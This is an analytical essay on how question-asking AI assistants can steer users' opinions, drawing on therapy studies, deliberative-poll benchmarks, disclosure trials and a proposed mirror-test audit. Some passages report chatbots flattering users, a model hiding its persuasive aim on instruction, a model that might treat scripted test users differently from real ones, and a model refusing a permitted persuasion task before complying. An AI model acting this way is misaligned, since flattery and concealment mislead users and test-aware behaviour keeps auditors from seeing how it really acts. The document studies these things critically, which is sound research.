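Psychotherapists faced the same problem long before chatbots. In the 1940s, the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed non-directive therapy, which he also called client-centred therapy (*Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers, 1946). The therapist accepts what clients say, restates it to show that he has understood, and trusts them to find their own way forward without his advice or interpretations. Many chatbots now restate what users say in the same way between their questions.

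Even restating what people say might influence them. *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* describes a 1950s experiment in which Verplanck had students hold ordinary conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know about the experiment. For ten minutes, the students agreed with or paraphrased every opinion, such as a statement that began "I think". All 24 people voiced opinions more often during this time. Among the 17 whose conversations began with a neutral period, the median share of opinions in their statements rose from 32% to 56%, then fell to 33% when the students began to disagree or stopped responding. Nobody seemed to notice anything odd.

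The students counted the opinions themselves while they talked, which is unreliable, and Nathan Azrin and colleagues challenged the result in 1961. The experiment also measured how often people gave opinions, not whether those opinions changed.

Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, looked for a similar effect in therapy itself. In a 1966 analysis, he had raters score excerpts from recordings of a long and successful course of therapy that Rogers had given to one patient. Rogers's empathy, warmth and directiveness varied with five of the nine kinds of patient behaviour that Truax examined, which would not have happened if Rogers had been completely non-directive. For example, he responded more warmly when the patient showed insight. During the therapy, four of those five kinds of behaviour changed in the direction that Rogers had encouraged, while only one of the other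 four changed significantly.

A single patient can't prove much, and Rogers may have warmed to one who was already getting better for other reasons. The behaviours that changed were ways of talking about problems, such as showing insight, not decisions such as whether to leave a marriage. Still, Rogers seems to have directed this patient even though he had built his method around not directing people, so sincerely wanting to leave people free is probably not enough to avoid steering them.

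A chatbot could easily do the same. It might reply "That's a thoughtful point" when a resident mentions clean air and "Can you say more?" when she mentions the cost. Nobody would have to program this difference, because language models can shift opinions without being told to.

### Foreseeing the direction

A question can influence users without steering them if developers cannot predict its effect, but the answers to some questions are highly predictable. Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, asked educated adults and adolescents the 50 questions that Socrates asks the slave in Plato's *Meno*. More than two thousand years later, most participants gave the same answers as the slave, including his mistakes, although they could have been wrong in many other ways. Somebody who knows how people usually answer can therefore plan several questions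 ahead to lead them to a conclusion.

Even when the questioner knows where the questions lead, the person answering them may not learn much. After following the whole lesson, almost half of Goldin's participants could not double the area of a square of a different size. Plato's Socrates expected something like this. He tells Meno that the slave's new beliefs are still like a dream, and that the slave would need to answer the same questions many times, in different forms, before he really knew the answer.

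Developers often cannot predict how a person will respond to an assistant's question, although answers in geometry are unusually easy to predict. If an assistant asks who would lose from a road charge, one resident may think of a nurse on the night shift and turn against the charge, while another may think of wealthy commuters and support it more strongly.

But the third premise can be true of a group without being true of each member, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Small average effects take a lot of data to find. If residents' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a developer would need to compare about 2,450 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference. A school with its own essay tutor cannot run a comparison that large, but a company with millions of users easily could, so it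 would have little excuse for not knowing about an effect it never tested for.

The direction in which an assistant steers a user is much easier to foresee when it stays silent about a known error. Suppose a resident reasons that the charge must work because traffic fell by a fifth during a trial. The assistant has information that the trial took place in August, when schools are on holiday and traffic falls anyway. If it asks only how confident she is, she will probably keep her mistaken conclusion.

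When an assistant usually asks about the weak points in a user's reasoning, its silence about a step gives her some reason to think the step is sound. The silence can therefore make her more confident in a mistake than she would have been alone. This weakens the defense that the assistant's silence did not influence her because she would have made the same mistake without it.

The developer can't solve this problem by having the assistant correct nobody, because a rule that treats everybody alike can still favour one conclusion. If more supporters of the charge than opponents rely on the August trial, never correcting factual errors helps the supporters. The same policy would help the opponents if they made most of the errors.

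Questions that challenge both sides equally can still favor one of them. Meyer and colleagues found that reflection weakened belief in an ordinary claim about as much as in conspiracy theories. Suppose 52 of 100 residents plan to vote for the charge and 48 against, and an assistant's questions make a quarter of each side unsure. That leaves 39 firm supporters, 36 firm opponents and 25 unsure. If all the unsure residents vote to leave things as they are, the charge loses 61 to 39, although it would have won without the questions.

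This assumes that doubt always favours the status quo, which isn't true of every vote. The unsure residents may also be right to be cautious, in which case the questions have improved their decision. But a developer who expects unsure people to vote this way can foresee who will benefit from more doubt, even if the assistant treats both sides the same way.

### Steering and manipulation

The fourth premise is close to a definition of steering as any choice by the assistant or its developer that foreseeably influences which conclusion a person reaches. On this definition, openly arguing for the road charge is also steering, and so is a teacher's reading list. The whole argument therefore shows that Socratic assistants can steer people, but not that they are worse than assistants that argue, or that they do anything wrong.

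Manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in people's reasoning, is a more serious charge. A practical test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Thaler and Sunstein similarly propose that a government should not adopt a policy it could not defend in public. The test of whether influence survives disclosure separates the cases in this section fairly well.

| Case | What the questioner would have to disclose | Would the influence still work? |
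|---|---|---|
| Socrates and the slave | "I drew the diagonal because it leads to the answer." | Yes, because the slave can still count the halves |
| Push poll | "I have no evidence that the councillor owns any shares." | Hardly, because the suspicion would lose its basis |
| Questions for supporters only | "I don't ask your opponents anything." | Partly, because supporters could still find the questions useful |
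| Silence about the August trial | "I have information about the trial that I haven't given you." | No, because the resident would ask for it |
| Equal questions for both sides | "These questions make people less sure, whether or not they are right." | Unclear, because some people would be more careful about giving up a belief |

Failing the test is a bad sign, but an influence that passes it may still be objectionable. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues found that people tended to stick with the default option on a form about end-of-life care even after the researchers had told them about the default. Some influences may therefore take advantage of people's habits even when disclosed.

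Another reply to the four-premise argument is that an aim differs from a side effect. Two developers could release identical assistants that make everyone less sure about the charge. One wants the charge to fail and has worked out that doubt will help. The other wants voters to think more carefully and regrets the effect on the vote. Only the first is running a campaign, even though users would have the same conversations with either assistant.

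Under this distinction, the second developer can at first call the shift an unfortunate side effect. If she then measures it and finds that different questions would make people think just as carefully without it, she can no longer say that, because keeping the old questions would be choosing to keep the shift. This defence isn't available for Argyle and colleagues' motivational interviewer, because its instructions specified the side that participants should move towards.

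Developers can also try to make the questions symmetrical. An assistant could ask both supporters and opponents what evidence would change their minds. It could also check that each question has a counterpart for the other side. If it asks opponents to think of a child with asthma, it should have an equally vivid question for supporters, perhaps about a cleaner who drives to work at four in the morning. This would rule out one-sided questioning and most push polls.

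Equal treatment doesn't always produce equal effects, nor should it. If opponents of the charge have weaker arguments, equally searching questions will probably change their views more. An assistant could move both sides equally only by going easier on the opponents. Expecting equal effects therefore makes most sense for disagreements mainly about values, and not for factual questions such as whether vaccines contain microchips.

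### Stating a view openly

If an assistant will influence people anyway, it may be better for it to say what it thinks. It could tell the resident, "I think the charge is worth trying, mainly because it would speed up the buses. The strongest objection is the cost to night workers." She then knows the assistant's view and can reject the argument, ask for the other side, or put the same question to a different assistant. If the assistant only asked questions that favored the charge, she would have no stated argument to reject.

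People don't always use this opportunity, however. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing false claims. An assistant that argues openly also reveals its conclusion but not how it selected the facts behind it. If it gave the same view to millions of people, it would push them all in one direction, whereas fair questions let people with different values reach different conclusions. So the argument from openness does not justify giving everyone an unrequested verdict on the road charge.

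It does count against hiding a verdict inside a question, as some of Lara and Deckers's suggested questions do, and against keeping quiet about the August trial. Questions are easier to defend when no verdict lies behind them, for example when the assistant asks how much extra burden on night workers the resident would accept in return for faster buses.

An assistant can also let users ask why it raised a question. A resident who suspects that it wants her to oppose the charge could ask why it brought up night workers. The assistant could reply that she had listed only benefits, that it would have asked an opponent about bus passengers, and that it slightly favours the charge. She could then discount the question or keep considering it. This keeps most of the benefit of asking questions and makes the assistant's reasons less hidden. But a language model's explanation of why it asked a question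 may not match what produced the question, so the explanation alone is weak evidence that the assistant isn't steering her.

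## How influence without advocacy can be measured and limited

To find out how an assistant influences people, researchers have to measure people's opinions before and after they use it. The simplest measure is the net shift, the change in a group's average opinion. The net shift can be zero even when everyone's opinion has changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Suppose 100 residents rate the road charge from 0 to 10. Fifty opponents rate it 1 and fifty supporters rate it 9, so the average is 5. After talking to an assistant, each resident moves one point towards the middle. The opponents are now at 2 and the supporters at 8, but the average is still 5.

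| What the residents do | Opponents end at | Supporters end at | Net shift | Average movement per person | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Everyone moves one point inwards | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Everyone moves one point outwards | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone moves one point up | 2 | 10 | +1 | 1 | 8 |

An assistant that changed nothing, one that brought the two sides together and one that drove them apart would all have a net shift of zero, so a zero doesn't show that an assistant is neutral. A net shift of one point doesn't show bias either, because support might rise for a good reason, such as the assistant correcting many residents who wrongly believed that the charge applied on Sundays.

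The net shift still matters because it can decide a vote, but researchers should report it together with the average movement and the gap. Average movement can be above zero even without any influence, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. For example, if a person's two ratings differ only by random error with a standard deviation of one point, the average movement is about 0.8 points. A study therefore needs a control group that rates the same policies twice without discussing them.

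### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Even a full set of these measures doesn't show whether an influence is good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, March 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence by comparing it with a deliberative poll, a procedure the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Researchers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the poll again.

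The comparison uses 65 proposals from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six of the twelve topics concern public policy, such as taxes, voting and energy. The other six, from a poll run with Meta, concern how AI chatbots should behave. If a deliberative poll raised support for new nuclear plants and lowered support for giving every adult $1,000 a month, a chatbot would match it by moving its users in the same directions.

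For the new experiment, 4,088 US adults rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot was one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Their only instruction for the policy discussions was to keep the model's name and maker secret. The suggested opening message asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner.

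The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the public policy questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions. Some of this movement is the inconsistency found in any repeated survey, but views shifted significantly more than in the travel group. The shifts were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers tell the AI to persuade.

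Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two were positively related for public policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in fifty. It doesn't measure how strong the relationship is. A model could also move people the opposite way on many individual proposals even though the overall relationship is positive.

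In the travel group, changes in opinion were not significantly related to the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that the policy discussion produced the match. But the travel group, with about 85 people per topic, was only a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were less precise and a real relationship would have been harder to detect.

The chatbots did not reduce polarisation, which is the best-known benefit of deliberative polls. In the original polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot discussions, it rose by 0.11 points for opinions about public policy and 0.10 for opinions about chatbots, although this rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after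 the chatbot discussions (+0.03).

Two processes can therefore produce similar net shifts even though only one brings people closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated them quite differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most of these qualities. A developer can't learn much about a model's influence by asking users how they liked the conversation.

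### What agreement with a poll can justify

This standard is appealing because people can accept it without agreeing on the right answer. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax may both accept that balanced information and discussion with people who disagree are a fair way to form an opinion. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as that process does, its influence is easier to defend.

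But a chatbot can reach the same result by telling each user how a past poll had turned out and pressing them to agree. It would score well on the comparison without helping anyone deliberate. Hewitt and colleagues accept that matching outcomes do not imply the same process, and they advise developers not to train models to score well on their benchmark. The match is therefore weak evidence that users' autonomy is intact, since autonomy depends on how people reached their opinions.

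The polls have limits too. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, so someone who thinks the experts lean to one side could see agreement between the polls and the chatbots as shared bias. All the data came from the US, and the idea that fair discussion makes influence legitimate comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls can also be outdated or missing. The researchers left out immigration because relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and a city with a new road charge will rarely have a poll to compare with.

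A mismatch isn't always a fault, because a chatbot may have information that the poll's participants didn't. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one at a time and being most suspicious of those that would benefit the company that made the model.

None of the six models had instructions to be Socratic, so the experiment measured the influence of ordinary discussion. A developer could repeat it with an assistant that only asks questions, and add a group that receives the poll's briefing materials. That would show whether questions alone shift opinions in the same direction as deliberation, and whether they do so better than the briefing materials.

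### A voice assistant with no assigned side

An ordinary assistant can also have an unintended leaning. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) compared an AI given no position with the same AI arguing for each side. The 616 UK participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while the control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

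The directive versions had instructions to maintain a position if it was tenable, but none to persuade. Compared with the control group, people moved by these amounts:

| The AI's instructions | Change on the 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| No position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

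The AI with no position moved people about as far as the AI arguing that feminism had gone too far, but in the opposite direction. It had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed with its leaning. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had a built-in leaning on this subject, which also made it better at arguing for one side than the other.

That conclusion is less certain because the control group's short recording took less time and thought than a ten-minute conversation, so some of the 0.37 points could come from thinking about feminism for longer. Participants may also have felt social pressure to sound progressive. The study covers one subject and one model, since retired, and it measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. It shows that leaving out an instruction to take sides does not guarantee a balanced effect, but it does not establish which way current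 assistants lean on other subjects.

The AI without a position brought in new facts or examples in 73% of its conversations, so it was not a Socratic assistant either. The rate was 98% for the AI that argued that feminism had not gone far enough and 88% for the one that argued the opposite. A second AI model classified the transcripts to produce these figures. In a test on 19 transcripts, it agreed with a human reader about 92% of the time.

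In the transcripts, the AI used leading questions significantly more often when it had to argue that feminism had gone too far than when it argued the other side. It also hedged more and changed the subject more often. A model may therefore fall back on leading questions when it is assigned a conclusion and has few good arguments for it.

In nearly all the conversations, the AI flattered the user or avoided any real challenge to them. This behaviour was not associated with changes of opinion, but was associated with how much people enjoyed the conversation and how closely they thought the AI agreed with them. Participants also found the AI about equally persuasive whichever instructions it had, although its actual effect differed.

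### Telling people what the assistant is trying to do

If people can't feel an assistant's influence, a notice might help them allow for it. In the August preprint *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of notice with 1,500 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model had the information-based instructions that worked best in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

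One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card and a banner that identified the chatbot as an AI. The third group saw the same AI label and a warning that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion. That group's card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, described its use of facts and expert opinions, and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim.

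| What people saw | Average move towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive aim | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% said so afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure users know when they are interacting with an AI system, but this result suggests that telling them may do little to limit its influence.

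Disclosing the aim halved the effect. People who saw the full notice reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than those who saw only the label. They also liked the chatbot less, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, but they did not become significantly angrier.

By contrast, Costello and colleagues' warning about persuasion did not clearly weaken the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs. The two results may be compatible, because the Costello experiment could have missed a reduction of this size and its participants did not see a card quoting the AI's secret instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all parts of their notice together, so it may have worked mainly because it exposed the concealment.

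A smaller effect isn't always an improvement, since a notice that made everyone discount good evidence by half would do harm. The trial measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved towards better-supported ones. The researchers also chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive, and they expect the notice to become somewhat less effective once people have seen it many times.

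The same kind of notice could work well for a Socratic assistant with a hidden aim. For example, if a campaign used Argyle and colleagues' motivational interviewer to win support for the road charge, the notice "This assistant will ask questions chosen to make you support the charge" would give users the information they need.

An assistant with no declared aim has nothing similar to disclose. A notice that it has no agenda might be sincere, but it could make people less careful about the influence the assistant still has. The voice assistant without a position could have truthfully displayed such a notice and still moved opinions on feminism.

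The developer could instead disclose the measured effect: "In tests, people who discussed feminism with this assistant moved 0.4 points out of 10 towards the view that it has not gone far enough." A user could then look for arguments on the other side. But an average is a poor guide to any one conversation, and some users might take the figure as a sign of what sensible people conclude. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test such a notice. It would also depend on the developer measuring honestly, just as a notice about an aim depends on the campaign being honest. That is why they want binding disclosures that outsiders can audit.

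### A mirror test

Choosing questions can steer people, so an audit of a Socratic assistant should also examine the questions themselves. One way would be a mirror test, in which the assistant talks to users who hold opposite views and the auditor compares how it treats them. This is a proposal, and neither Hewitt's nor Frantzi's team ran it. For the road charge, it could work as follows:

1. The auditor writes pairs of users whose arguments have the same structure and the same flaw. A supporter argues that the charge works because traffic fell by a fifth during the trial. An opponent argues that it ruins shops because sales fell by a fifth during the trial. Both forget that the trial took place during the August holidays.
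2. A language model plays each user in several hundred conversations with the assistant.
3. The auditor counts the questions each side receives, separating those that challenge an argument from those that only ask the user to say more. The count should also include leading questions, praise, and corrections of the August mistake.
4. Raters judge how hard each question is to answer, without knowing which side received it as far as the wording allows.
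5. Real supporters and opponents talk either to the assistant or to a chatbot about something unrelated, and the auditor compares how far each side moves.

Suppose the assistant asks supporters an average of four challenging questions and opponents an average of two. In ordinary conversations, the supporters might have had weaker arguments. Here both sides' arguments have the same flaw, so the difference is much more likely to come from the assistant.

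Counting questions isn't enough on its own to show whether an assistant treats both sides equally, because some questions are far harder than others. An assistant could ask each side four questions but give one side easy ones, such as "What makes you think so?", and the other side harder ones, such as "Which study shows that the fall wasn't caused by the holidays?"

Frantzi and colleagues made a related comparison by checking whether the AI engaged with users' reasons. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 92% of users who agreed with it and 24% of those who disagreed. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, the figures were 95% and 83%. But their AI was arguing for a side and the users' arguments were not matched, whereas a mirror test would check for such gaps in an assistant that is supposed to take no side.

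The last step is the most expensive. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an auditor would need nearly 20,000 people, about 4,900 in each of four groups, for a good chance of detecting that the assistant moves supporters two points further than opponents. Adjusting for people's first ratings would reduce the total to about 7,000 if first and second ratings had a 0.8 correlation. The scripted conversations are much cheaper and could be repeated after every update.

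Unequal effects would be harder to interpret than unequal questions, because one side of a real dispute may have weaker arguments. An assistant could also pass the whole test and still guide users poorly. It might ignore the August mistake on both sides, or never mention a third option, such as a charge that applies only at rush hour. And a model that detected the test might treat the scripted users more evenly than real ones.

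### What developers ask of their models

Developers' own rules mostly concern what a model should try to do, not its measured effect. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first edition included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A strict reading of that default would discourage a model from correcting a resident who misunderstood the August trial.

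The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* took a less absolute approach under the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The *Model Spec* also commits the company to giving users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible.

OpenAI has revised the document twice since the summer of 2026. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That guidance is directly relevant to when a questioning assistant should correct a user. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the October revision reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency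 is the closest of these to epistemic autonomy, although it also covers people's control over what an AI does for them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also rules out deliberately vague answers, but it gives a different reason for restraint, which is the number of people Claude talks to. That reason applies even to a model that has no purpose beyond answering well, whereas OpenAI's phrase about steering with an agenda concerns the purpose of an answer. Neither company requires its assistant to respond to contested questions only with questions of its own.

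Rules for a company's own chatbot may not bind other businesses that use the same model. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow some of the principles it set for its own products, but did not require them to. The disclosure trial shows what this can allow. During preparations, in five of ten attempts, GPT-5.6 Terra refused to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", and offered to compare tax systems instead. After Rauchfleisch and Jungherr softened the wording but kept the instruction that the model hide its aim, it argued for the tax in all ten attempts.

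A rule about agendas also can't detect an unintended leaning. Letting users choose a questioning mode doesn't solve this, because they can't see the average effect of either mode. Developers could also commit to publishing, for a fixed list of contested questions, how far and in which direction users' views move, and how the assistant treats matched users on opposite sides. They could repeat these tests after each update and explain any large difference.

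Such a commitment would have to tolerate some imbalance. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no AI system can be completely neutral but that developers can approximate neutrality, which makes it a matter of degree. At least on questions about values, an assistant that moves people 0.1 points in one direction is closer to neutral than one that moves them a full point.

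Hewitt and colleagues found that models from six companies moved opinions in much the same way. Consulting several assistants in search of neutrality may therefore do little to cancel out their leanings. A resident who asks three chatbots about the road charge may get nearly the same influence three times.
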